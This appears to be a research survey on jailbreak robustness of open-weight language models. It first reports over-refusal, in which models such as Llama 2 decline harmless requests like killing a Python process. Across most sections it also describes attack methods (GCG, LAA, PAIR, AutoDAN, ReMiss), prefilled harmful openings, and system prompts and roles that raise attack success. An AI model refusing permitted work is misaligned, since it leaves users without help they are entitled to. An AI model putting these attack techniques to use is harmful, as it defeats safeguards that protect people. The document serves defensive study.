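Ordinary training rarely teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful reply. People who write example refusals don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what would follow one. Training can also make a model much safer by changing only how its replies open. When Qi and colleagues made the base version of Llama 2 begin with a stock refusal, its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording.

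Shallow refusal would help an attack such as GCG, which targets only the opening of the reply. The probability of a complete harmful reply is the probability of a harmful opening multiplied by the probability that the model continues from it. If these are 0.0001 and 0.9, the model looks very safe, but an attack that raises the probability of the opening to 0.5 obtains a harmful reply 45% of the time. If the model could still refuse after a harmful opening, so that the probability of continuing was only 0.05, the same attack would succeed 2.5% of the time.

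Qi and colleagues tested this by training Llama 2 7B on 256 "recovery" examples, in which the reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They mixed these with harmless instructions to preserve the model's usual behaviour. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | Original Llama 2 7B | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful reply supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
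| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, the 330 harmful requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Repeated sampling at varied settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

After the training, attacks that supply the opening almost never succeeded, and GCG's success rate fell by half or more. Some of this improvement may come from additional ordinary refusal training, because the reply was a plain refusal in half of the draws from the safety examples. GCG may have remained more effective than the other attacks because its suffix stays in the prompt throughout the reply and can keep suppressing refusal after the opening.

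Recovery training helped Gemma 2 9B less in tests reported in *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025). AutoDAN succeeded against the trained model 94% of the time, compared with 92% for the original. When the researchers supplied 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the trained model refused between 47% and 61% of the time across four sets of requests, while the original almost never did. But 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions reduced the trained model's refusal rate after a 100-token harmful opening from 90% to 10%.

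Shallow refusal does not easily explain why some models resist GCG and others do not. Qi and colleagues found it in two models, one of which was Llama 2, the standard example of a resistant model. R2D2 also resisted GCG but often continued a harmful reply that the attacker had begun. A model's refusal can therefore be shallow and still resist GCG. Recovery training shows that deeper refusal can make a model more robust, but it does not show that existing models differ in robustness because their refusals differ in depth.

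Safety training can also be useful when it mainly changes the start of a reply. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to begin each reply by assessing the user's intent and stating whether they would comply. Most of the change in KL divergence occurred in this short opening. The share of safe replies under multi-turn attacks rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3 8B, although needless refusals also increased. By contrast, *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a method that trains models to reason about safety and keeps the divergence high throughout the reply.

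### Harm signals late in a reply

A model's activations can encode that an answer is harmful even as the model continues writing it. Zhang and colleagues tested this in models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families. They paused a reply partway through, inserted the chat-template marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and read the activations at that marker. A linear classifier using these activations distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy on validation data. It was considerably less accurate when it used activations from the last token of the reply.

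The signal persisted for up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text. In models with strong safety tuning, inserting the marker was often enough to make the model stop and refuse. In a small Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it worked less well, but the classifier still detected nearly all the harmful replies. Weakly tuned models therefore seem to have much the same information about harm as strongly tuned ones, and differ more in whether that information leads to a refusal. (A classifier trained on labelled conversations can also pick up information that the model itself makes no use of.)

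Blocking replies that the classifier flagged reduced average attack success on Gemma 2 9B from more than 50% to 2% across GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP. The intervention adds a detector to the model, so it doesn't explain the model's own resistance. The attacks described in the paper targeted only the model's replies, and one that also targeted the classifier might succeed more often. Anyone with the model's weights could also run it without the classifier.

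### Similar models share weaknesses

Researchers do not appear to have measured refusal suppression or refusal depth across many models and then used the results to predict which models would resist a new attack. In the largest study of internal activations, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) instead examined whether a jailbreak that works on one model will also work on another. They tested 20 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, giving each model 10,329 jailbreak prompts and sampling ten replies to each prompt.

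Researchers measured the similarity between models on 10,000 harmless prompts, so that refusals would not affect the measurement. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations in each model and compared the lists. If two models' lists have 40 prompts in common, they contain 160 different prompts in total, so the similarity is 40 out of 160, or 0.25. When two models were very similar, the jailbreak prompts that worked best on one were always good predictors of success on the other. Dissimilar models sometimes shared weaknesses too, but less predictably.

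The researchers then deliberately increased the similarity by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions. Training Qwen2.5 14B on Gemma 2 27B's answers raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. After this training, jailbreaks that worked on the imitator worked better on the model it imitated, and two other pairs gave the same result. This fits Zou and colleagues' explanation for why attacks on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, carried over to GPT models. But the imitator also picks up the other model's style, so the experiment does not prove that similar activations made the jailbreaks carry over.

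Shared representations could also explain why models in the same family tend to have similar attack success rates. But two similar models may both be robust or both be weak. Angell and colleagues can therefore predict that a jailbreak for one Llama model will probably work on its close relative, but not whether Llama models are harder to break than Qwen models.

*Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the internals of Llama 2 and Llama 3 more directly, by taking answers from their intermediate layers. In both models, layers where GCG reached a lower loss were also easier to jailbreak. Llama 3's earlier layers resisted attack mainly because they could barely follow instructions, while Llama 2's earlier layers were almost as easy to attack as the full model. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and the loss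 measures how well the search went but doesn't explain why.

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) is the broadest attempt to predict overall vulnerability, covering 79 open and closed models. It predicts each model's vulnerability by comparing its replies to a set of prompts with other models' replies, without using activations. Models that reply alike often come from the same family, and family is already a good guide to robustness. An internal measure would be more informative if it could predict differences between closely related models, such as the drop in resistance between Tulu 3's SFT and DPO checkpoints.

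## System prompts, assigned roles and reasoning mode

A model's response to an attack also depends on the text that comes before the attack. Anyone who deploys an open-weight model can change its system prompt and, with some models, turn on a mode that makes the model reason in writing before it answers. A published attack success rate therefore reflects both the weights and the settings, and some of the difference between model families could come from the settings.

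Some system prompts include instructions to avoid harmful content, while others only give the model a personality or a job. Many tests use no system prompt.

### The same attack under different roles

Park and colleagues tested whether system prompts unrelated to safety affect an attack's success. They ran PAIR, LAA and AutoDAN on seven open-weight models in a default ("vanilla") setup and saved the attack text. They then sent the same text to each model under five other system prompts, each describing a person high in one of the "Big Five" personality traits.

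They used 50 AdvBench requests and turned off random sampling, so that chance in the replies could not explain a difference. GPT-4 judged the replies, and only its highest score counted as a success. Without an attack, no model complied with any request under any of the prompts. With LAA, these were the success rates in percent:

| Model | Vanilla | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
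|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 14 | 58 | 16 | 10 | 44 |
| Llama 2 13B | 14 | 38 | 14 | 18 | 6 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88 | 84 | 76 | 80 | 72 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 82 | 86 | 38 | 52 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 96 | 90 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
| Mistral 7B | 98 | 100 | 92 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Vicuna 7B | 96 | 98 | 94 | 96 | 96 | 96 |

The conscientious prompt caused the largest rise in attack success, though it describes someone disciplined and cautious and might have been expected to make a model safer. The two largest falls, of 52 points each, were on Llama 3.1 8B, where the extraverted prompt cut LAA's success rate from 90% to 38% and the agreeable prompt cut AutoDAN's from 54% to 2%. LAA's success rate on Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 was at least 90% with every prompt, but PAIR's on Vicuna ranged from 26% to 40%, and AutoDAN's on Mistral from 8% to 20%.

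No personality prompt was consistently safe or unsafe across models and attacks. The conscientious prompt raised LAA's success rate on Llama 2 7B by 56 percentage points, but it did not change LAA's success rate on Llama 2 13B or AutoDAN's on Llama 2 7B.

In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personality prompts gave a higher success rate than the vanilla state. This is weak evidence that vanilla tests understate the risk. If all six setups were interchangeable, the vanilla state would have the highest rate about one time in six, so at least one personality prompt would still beat it in about 17 or 18 combinations. The size of the biggest changes is much better evidence that the system prompt matters.

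Everyday roles also had large effects. The researchers tried LAA on both Llama 2 models with 15 role prompts that people had shared online. On the 7B model, the attack's success rate ranged from 10% for an executive assistant to 86% for a creative writing coach. On the 13B model, it ranged from 4% for a performance engineer to 64% for a philosophy tutor. A role's effect on one model did not reliably predict its effect on the other. For example, the success rate with the data analyst role was 74% on the 7B model and 12% on the 13B model.

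Part of this effect may come from removing a safety prompt. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), which introduced LAA, gives Llama 2 and Llama 3 a system prompt that tells them to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Park and colleagues followed the official settings for each attack but do not specify the vanilla system prompt. If they used this one, every role prompt also removed a safety instruction. That would help explain why all 15 roles made Llama 2 7B easier to break, with an average success rate of 52%, but not why the rate was 10% for some roles and 86% for others.

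The jump on Llama 2 7B also depends on which requests are used. It appeared again in a test on all 520 AdvBench requests, where the conscientious prompt raised LAA's success rate from 1.5% to 53.9%. On JailbreakBench and a third set, MaliciousInstruct, LAA never succeeded against this model under any of the six prompts. Success on those two sets was judged by phrase matching, but the jump on AdvBench also appeared under phrase matching, so the judging method probably doesn't explain the difference.

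The zero on JailbreakBench is also odd because the benchmark's own test of LAA on Llama 2 7B gave 90%. Random sampling may account for some of the gap. When Park and colleagues turned on sampling at the original LAA paper's setting, the vanilla success rate on AdvBench rose from 2% to 20%, and the differences between the system prompts shrank.

On Llama 2 13B, the researchers also had GPT-4o reword each personality prompt and kept ten versions of each. The traits stayed in the same order, from an average of 46.8% for openness down to 18.4% for agreeableness, so a prompt's meaning has a consistent effect on a given model and attack. But all five averages were 6 to 17 points higher than the rates for the original wording, so the exact words also matter.

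An attacker who knew the role in advance gained little from it. When the researchers ran LAA with the personality prompt already in place, success rates changed by at most 12 points, and about 80% of the optimized text on Llama 2 7B was unchanged. LAA at its default settings evidently does not adapt much to the role, so a search that adapted more might succeed more often.

The roles did not weaken all refusals equally. With Llama 2 7B, 67% of requests about terrorism and 60% of those about endangering children failed under all six prompts, compared with 12% of requests for malware. (The first two categories had only 12 and 10 requests.)

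### Scoring stability

To summarize how much the system prompt matters, Park and colleagues propose a State Sensitivity Indicator (SSI). For a set $S$ of system prompts, with success rates between 0 and 1, it is one minus twice their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{SSI} = 1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\left(\mathrm{ASR}_s - \overline{\mathrm{ASR}}\right)^2}$$

For Llama 2 7B under LAA, the six rates are 2, 14, 58, 16, 10 and 44%, with a mean of 24%. The squared deviations are 484, 100, 1156, 64, 196 and 400. They average 400, so the standard deviation is 20 points, or 0.20, and the indicator is 1 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.60.

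A high score means only that the success rate is stable, and that rate can be very high. Vicuna scores 0.977 because LAA nearly always works on it. A model that always complied would score 1, the same as Llama 3 8B, which never complied under AutoDAN.

Success rates near 100% also cannot vary much. Vicuna's six rates average 96%, and they would vary most if five were 100% and one were 76%. The standard deviation would then be about 9 points, so Vicuna's score could not fall below about 0.82, whereas Llama 2 7B scored 0.60.

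The indicator can separate models that look alike in a single test. LAA's vanilla success rates were 88% on Llama 3 8B and 90% on Llama 3.1 8B, but the models score 0.881 and 0.621 on the indicator. Llama 3.1 8B is less stable but arguably better, since its low score comes from prompts under which it was harder to break. Park and colleagues recommend reporting the indicator alongside the attack success rate, without which the indicator is hard to interpret.

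### Predicting success from activations

Park and colleagues also looked for signs of these changes inside Llama 2 13B, building on the finding that a direction in a model's activations controls refusal. They trained a linear classifier to predict whether LAA would succeed, using the activation at the last token of the input. The data covered 50 requests under the six setups. Given one successful and one failed attack, the classifier ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. Each setup's average position along the classifier's direction had a correlation of 0.94 with its success rate.

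That correlation is less impressive than it looks because it comes from only a handful of setups, and a classifier that predicts individual successes well will almost automatically place setups with more successes further along its direction. In a harder test on the 15 shared roles, which were new to the classifier, the correlation was 0.61, which accounts for a little over a third of the variance. The researchers do not claim that movement along this direction causes the attacks to succeed, and they suspect that the classifier partly picked up features of the personality prompts themselves.

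### Safety prompts as a defence

Developers can also write a system prompt specifically to resist attacks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, tested two kinds. An identity prompt tells the model that it is a safe and harmless assistant, and a task prompt tells it that its task is to give safe replies. The researchers put AdvBench requests into six hand-written jailbreak templates and measured the percentage of safe replies:

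| Model | No safety prompt | Identity prompt | Task prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 86.5 | 95.5 | 92.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.0 | 94.6 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.6 | 98.8 | 93.1 |
| Qwen3 8B with reasoning | 52.0 | 90.8 | 77.4 |

The identity prompt and the task prompt both helped every model, but text that followed them could undo some of the benefit. When the researchers added three harmless questions and answers after the task prompt, Qwen 7B's share of safe replies fell from 96.5% to 75.3%. They conclude that such examples strengthen identity prompts and weaken task prompts. The claim about identity prompts is weakly supported, because the examples' average effect on them across all four datasets was slightly negative.

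A system prompt can affect a model's safety even without a jailbreak. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an open reasoning model for cybersecurity that passed 54.25% of HarmBench's tests with no system prompt and 93% with one.

Templates are a weak test of a defence because they don't adapt to it. *Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* (2024) comes closer to a search. It describes using GPTFuzzer to collect 300 jailbreaks for each model under each of three conditions: a short system prompt, a long one and none. The researchers then tried each collection under the other two conditions. These are the combined success rates in percent:

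| Model | No system prompt | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.0 | 32.7 | 10.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 78.5 | 94.3 | 44.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | 93.0 | 91.3 | 83.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | 96.0 | 96.3 | 95.3 |

The long prompt greatly reduced jailbreak success against Llama 2 but did little to protect Vicuna. The short prompt could be worse than no prompt, since jailbreaks collected under the long prompt worked on Llama 2 13B 97% of the time with the short prompt and 68% with none. Replacing the prompts with synonymous sentences of similar length also changed the success rates for every model except Vicuna.

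These figures measure how well jailbreaks carry over from one system prompt to another. GPTFuzzer still found its 300 jailbreaks for Llama 2 with the long prompt in place, so the prompt did not keep a new search from succeeding.

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, measured a safety prompt's effect on a stronger attack. Their method, ReMiss, trains a language model to write readable text to add to a request. It looks for text that makes the target model favour a harmful reply over a harmless one more than its pretrained version does. They interpret this shift as a gap in what safety tuning rewarded. With ten tries per request, ReMiss succeeded on 10.6% of AdvBench test requests to Llama 2 7B without a safety prompt and 5.8% with one. The success rate fell by nearly half, but the difference was only five requests, from 11 to 6. A safety reminder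 had also stopped PAIR on the same model in JailTrickBench.

A safety prompt is useful when someone other than the attacker hosts the model and controls its setup. An attacker who runs the weights can delete the prompt, so it doesn't protect the model from them.

### Reasoning before answering

Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning made models more vulnerable to jailbreak templates. Turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3 8B's rate of safe replies from 99.0% to 97.3% on plain requests, and from 75.6% to 52.0% under the templates. For a 7-billion-parameter Pangu model from Huawei, the rate under the templates fell from 84.3% to 42.1%.

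An optimization attack gives a similar result. Yang (2025), in *The Cost of Thinking*, ran GCG on four Qwen3 models with reasoning off and on. Because users can switch the mode in these models, the weights are the same in both conditions. Success rates are in percent:

| Model | AdvBench, off | AdvBench, on | HarmBench, off | HarmBench, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 73.3 | 90.2 | 79.5 | 88.0 |
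| Qwen3 1.7B | 5.6 | 33.3 | 26.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.0 | 6.2 | 18.5 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.8 | 9.2 | 13.0 | 26.0 |

AutoDAN's success rate on Qwen3 8B also rose, from 23% to 40%. The AutoDAN figures are almost identical for AdvBench and HarmBench at every model size, so they may come from a single set of tests. Yang reports even larger differences for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but the non-reasoning baselines in those comparisons are different models, so the results also reflect differences in training.

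Yang's scoring method may have exaggerated the effect. An attack counted as successful only if three language models all judged the reply harmful, and an example in their instructions includes the written reasoning as part of the reply. A model that worked through a harmful request and then refused could therefore have been counted as jailbroken.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that this distinction matters. The researchers gave 12 open models plain harmful requests and varied the length of their reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The final answers hardly changed. Qwen3 8B, for example, refused about 70% of the requests at every length. But the share of reasoning traces without harmful content fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the reasoning grew longer. Harmful reasoning is a problem for an open-weight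 model because the user can read it.

Yang also found that harmful replies contained longer reasoning than safe ones. That does not show that long reasoning causes compliance, since refusing takes less reasoning than answering. About 80% of the harmful replies contained phrases such as "illegal and unethical", so the models had often identified the problem and still answered.

Other results suggest that reasoning can help. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025) reported that its closed o1 models generally became more robust as they reasoned for longer, although some prompts could make them reason less and leave them easier to attack. The most striking result for open models comes from *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), which used an automated multi-turn attack. The attack succeeded on 97% of requests to Kimi K2 and 42% of those to Kimi K2 Thinking.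 But Kimi K2 Thinking is a separate release with its own training, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

The effect of reasoning also depends on the attack. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) found similar overall attack success rates against a group of models with reasoning (42.5%) and a group without it (45.5%). But TAP succeeded 63% of the time against the reasoning models and 31% against the others, and attacks that add text to the end of a prompt succeeded 29.9% of the time against the reasoning models and 7.7% against the others. The reasoning models must have done better against other attacks for the overall rates to be so close.

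Reasoning may help mainly when a model has a clear rule to apply. Wu and colleagues also tested prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions that the model should ignore. When their prompts told QwQ 32B to ignore such instructions, it did so about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. Similarly, the identity prompt in Wang and colleagues' tests narrowed the gap between Qwen3 8B's two modes from 24 points to 8. When Yang started Qwen3 8B's reasoning with a sentence telling it to check whether the request was safe, GCG's success rate on HarmBench fell from 26% to 0.6%. Asking for a safe answer in the prompt reduced it to zero, although an attacker who knew about either instruction could search again with it in place.

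Training can also teach a model to use its reasoning for safety. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) compares several ways of doing this. Models that learned to reason by imitation resisted GCG better than models trained by reinforcement learning without reasoning, but resisted PAIR less well. GCG sometimes corrupted a model's reasoning, but the model still answered safely.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that thousands of tokens of extra reasoning made one image-reading model significantly more robust to altered images, but only after researchers had trained its image-processing part to resist them. If text jailbreaks work the same way, reasoning would widen existing differences between models more than it would make up for weak safety training.

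### Default prompts and differences between families

Several well-known comparisons between model families gave the models different system prompts. HarmBench specifies each model's default system prompt. Llama 2's default at the time included an instruction to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only described it as a helpful assistant. In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues likewise gave Llama 2 a safety prompt and Vicuna a neutral one. PAIR's much higher success rate on Vicuna in that benchmark therefore reflects the prompts as well as the weights.

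Arditi and colleagues swapped system prompts between models whose refusal direction they had removed, which helps separate the prompt's effect from the model's. Llama 2's default prompt had greatly reduced the attack success rate on the altered Llama 2 7B, but giving it to the altered Qwen 7B in place of Qwen's own prompt only lowered the rate from 79.2% to 75.5%. Across 12 varied system prompts, the rate averaged 30.0% for Llama 2 (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% for Qwen (standard deviation 5.9 points). The same prompts evidently affect Llama 2 much more, which suggests that sensitivity to the system prompt comes from training.

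Removing the refusal direction may have made Qwen less responsive to safety prompts than usual, though. Safety prompts clearly helped the unaltered Qwen 7B in Wang and colleagues' tests.

System prompts cannot explain the largest differences between model families. Without a safety prompt, ReMiss succeeded on 10.6% of requests to Llama 2 7B, compared with 98.1% for Vicuna 7B and 100% for Mistral 7B. Vicuna also remained easy to break when given the long prompt that protected Llama 2, and Meade and colleagues' DistilLlama2 was quickly broken even with Llama 2's system prompt. Most of Llama 2's advantage over Vicuna under these attacks must therefore come from its weights.

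But when models are closer in safety, the prompt can change which one is safer. Under Wang and colleagues' templates, Llama 2 7B was 11 points safer than Qwen3 8B when neither had a safety prompt, but Qwen3 was 3 points safer with the identity prompt. Under LAA, giving Llama 2 7B the role of creative writing coach raised the attack's success rate against it to 86%, within 10 points of the rate against Vicuna in the vanilla state.

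## Whether robust models refuse more harmless requests

A model that refused every request would resist every jailbreak, but it would be useless. Resistant models may have the same problem to a lesser degree, declining harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones. Researchers call this over-refusal. Llama 2 is known for both robustness and over-refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes its answer to a question about how to kill a Python process, which means ending a running program. Llama 2 said that it could not help to harm or kill any living being, "including a Python process".

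One example doesn't show that models that resist jailbreaks also tend to refuse more harmless requests. Most studies of the question compare over-refusal with refusal of harmful requests that nobody has optimized against the model. A model can refuse those requests reliably and still be easy to jailbreak.

### Measuring over-refusal

In *XSTEST*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions that share words or topics with harmful ones. The questions fall into ten types, with 25 of each, including words with two meanings (where to buy a can of coke), figures of speech (killing time), violence in video games, and private details of fictional characters. The test also has 200 harmful questions, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. They wrote these by making small edits to the harmless ones, such as asking how to kill a person instead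 of a Python process.

The researchers labelled the replies by hand. A partial refusal is one that declines and then answers anyway, as when Llama 2 warned against harmful activities before suggesting ways to kill time at an airport. These are the results in percent:

| Model | Harmless, fully refused | Harmless, partly refused | Harmful, fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0 | 21.6 | 99.5 |
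| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0 | 15.6 | 97.5 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8 | 0.8 | 23.5 |
| Mistral 7B, guardrail prompt | 9.6 | 9.2 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 97.5 |

The 38% figure is for Llama 2 with its original system prompt. Removing the prompt cut full refusals of harmless questions by more than half. Meta stopped recommending the prompt after criticism, including an early version of this study. Mistral 7B answered almost every question, including most of the harmful ones, until the researchers added a system prompt about safety.

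With its original prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that placed violence in a safe setting. It usually identified the setting correctly, for example as a video game, but still refused. Röttger and colleagues think that models are too sensitive to particular words, perhaps because a word like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests during safety training. They could not check this because neither Meta nor Mistral has published the training data. Later models behave similarly. Llama 3 8B, for example, refused to respond to a message from someone who was proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory.

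### A lower threshold or better discrimination

Suppose a model gives every request a danger score and refuses those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the model refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. If the scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, the model can refuse more of the harmful requests without refusing more of the harmless ones.

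The sensitivity index $d'$, from signal detection theory, measures how well a model tells them apart. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests it refuses and $B$ the share of harmless ones. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(B)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 1.645 for 95% and −1.645 for 5%. If the scores of both kinds of request follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on $\mu_H$ and $\mu_B$, and the threshold is $t$, then $z(H) = \mu_H - t$ and $z(B) = \mu_B - t$. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold and leaves the distance between the two curves.

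In an invented example, a cautious model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 38% of harmless ones, so its $d'$ is 1.645 + 0.305 = 1.95. A more discerning model refuses 90% and 5%, so its $d'$ is 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93. The cautious model would score higher on a test made up only of harmful requests. But if the discerning model's threshold were lowered until it also refused 95% of harmful requests, it would refuse only 10% of harmless ones. The cautious model would still refuse about 25% of harmless requests if its threshold were raised until it refused 90% of harmful ones.

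For full refusals in XSTest, the index is about 2.9 for Llama 2 with its system prompt and 3.0 without it. The prompt seems mainly to have lowered the model's threshold for refusing. Mistral's index rose from 1.7 to 2.5 with the guardrail prompt, so that prompt also helped the model tell the questions apart. GPT-4 scored highest at 3.5.

The Llama 2 values are rough, because the model fully refused all but one of the harmful questions with its prompt and all but five without it. It partly refused the rest. Counting partial refusals as refusals would raise the refusal rate on harmful questions to 100% in both cases and make $d'$ infinite.

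### Correlations without an optimization attack

XSTest soon became too easy, and Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of its harmless questions. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger test, which was built automatically. One language model rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones that other models might still refuse, and three other models voted on whether each result was harmless. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts. The test also includes a hard set of about 1,000 harmless prompts that several leading models had refused, and 600 harmful prompts.

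Researchers tested 32 open and closed models without system prompts. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. A value of 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both sets. The researchers concluded that, for most models, greater safety comes with more over-refusal.

The correlation alone does not show whether models differ in their thresholds or in how well they discriminate. Calculating $d'$ from the published rates suggests that they differ in both. Refusal rates are in percent:

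| Model | Hard harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 57.4 | 94.7 | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 12.7 | 62.1 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.7 | 96.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 87.4 | 99.6 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.3 | 95.0 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0 | 91.0 | 1.8 |

The two versions of GPT-3.5 refused at different rates almost entirely because their thresholds for refusing differed. The later version refused far fewer harmless prompts and far fewer harmful ones, but was no better at telling them apart. GPT-4 Turbo refused as few harmless prompts as the later version and slightly more harmful ones than the earlier version, so a model can refuse plain harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones.

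A system prompt that asked for safe and helpful answers also affected models differently. GPT-3.5's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 on harmless ones, which left its $d'$ at roughly 1.4. Mistral Large's refusal rate rose by about 20 points on harmful prompts and 10 on harmless ones, which raised its $d'$ from about 1.9 to 2.3.

OR-Bench's hard set overstates how often models refuse in ordinary use. Llama 2 7B refused 87.4% of the hard set but only 16.5% of the full 80,000 prompts. Models whose refusals helped to choose the hard prompts are also almost certain to do badly on them. Llama 3.1 came out after the first version of OR-Bench, which may make its results look better than they should.

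Some of the hard prompts may be harmful. In an example calculation, Cui and colleagues put the chance that a prompt which passed moderation is harmful at 1.8%, though they think the true figure is lower. But 1.8% of 80,000 is about 1,400 prompts, which is more than the hard set contains. Selecting prompts that several models refuse would tend to pick out the harmful ones.

*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs from an Unveiling Perspective of Safety* (2025) also shows how much the choice of prompts affects refusal rates. It uses models' internal representations to pick OR-Bench prompts close to the boundary between answering and refusing. Llama 2 models refused relatively few of the original prompts, but their refusal rates rose sharply on this selection. DeepSeek-R1's rates changed less.

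Al Hasan and Biswas, writing in May 2026, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Cui and colleagues. They audited 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation ($r$ = −0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance. A trade-off would have produced a clearly negative value, because models that refuse more harmless prompts would give fewer harmful replies. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, in percent:

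| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 10.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 7B | 0.3 | 29.7 |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7 | 11.7 |

Airavata, a small Indian model, strongly affects the correlation because it refused more than three times as many harmless prompts as any other model and still gave many harmful replies. Without it, the correlation on OR-Bench is about −0.38. This suggests a trade-off, though with so few models it could be due to chance.

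Unreliable scoring of harmful replies could also hide a relationship. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge the replies. The two judges' estimates of over-refusal correlated almost perfectly across models ($r$ = 0.99), but their estimates of harmful compliance correlated much less ($r$ = 0.36). The audit also measures harmful compliance, whereas Cui and colleagues measured refusal of harmful prompts. These measures differ when a model gives a harmless answer to a harmful prompt, which counts as neither a refusal nor harmful compliance.

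Studies that use the same prompts can still report different over-refusal rates. Cui and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B refused 16.5% of the 80,000 harmless prompts and Llama 3 8B refused 6.8%, while the audit found about equal rates for the two models. Cui and colleagues used phrase matching to detect refusals in the full set and the audit used a language model, which may explain part of the disagreement.

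The audit is still good evidence that a model can refuse plain harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones, since Qwen2.5 7B handled both kinds almost perfectly. But Qwen2.5 7B is not robust to attack, because PAIR and LAA both often succeeded against it in tests by Xu and colleagues.

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) used newly generated prompts that models could not have seen in training. The harmful prompts were reworded from documented incidents involving AI, and the harmless ones were worded much like harmful requests. Human annotators checked a sample of 200 of each. Across the 14 models in the paper's main results, the rank correlation between responding safely to harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.78, not far below the value for OR-Bench. The prompts were harder than plain requests but were not optimized against individual models.

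### Over-refusal beside resistance to PAIR

aiXamine, from the same research group, tests the question more directly because it includes PAIR, which adapts to each target. It also measures over-refusal with four sets of prompts, one of them from OR-Bench. (This appears to be the hard set, since GPT-4o refused about 7% of it in both studies.) The table compares the percentage of PAIR attacks that each model resisted with its refusals of harmless prompts. The last column comes from SSP-Bench.

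| Model | PAIR attacks resisted | OR-Bench prompts refused | New harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99 | 57 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 96 | 19 | 3 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 88 | 85 | 13 |
| GPT-5 mini (closed) | 75 | 34 | 7 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 72 | 77 | Not listed |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 (closed) | 41 | 80 | 32 |
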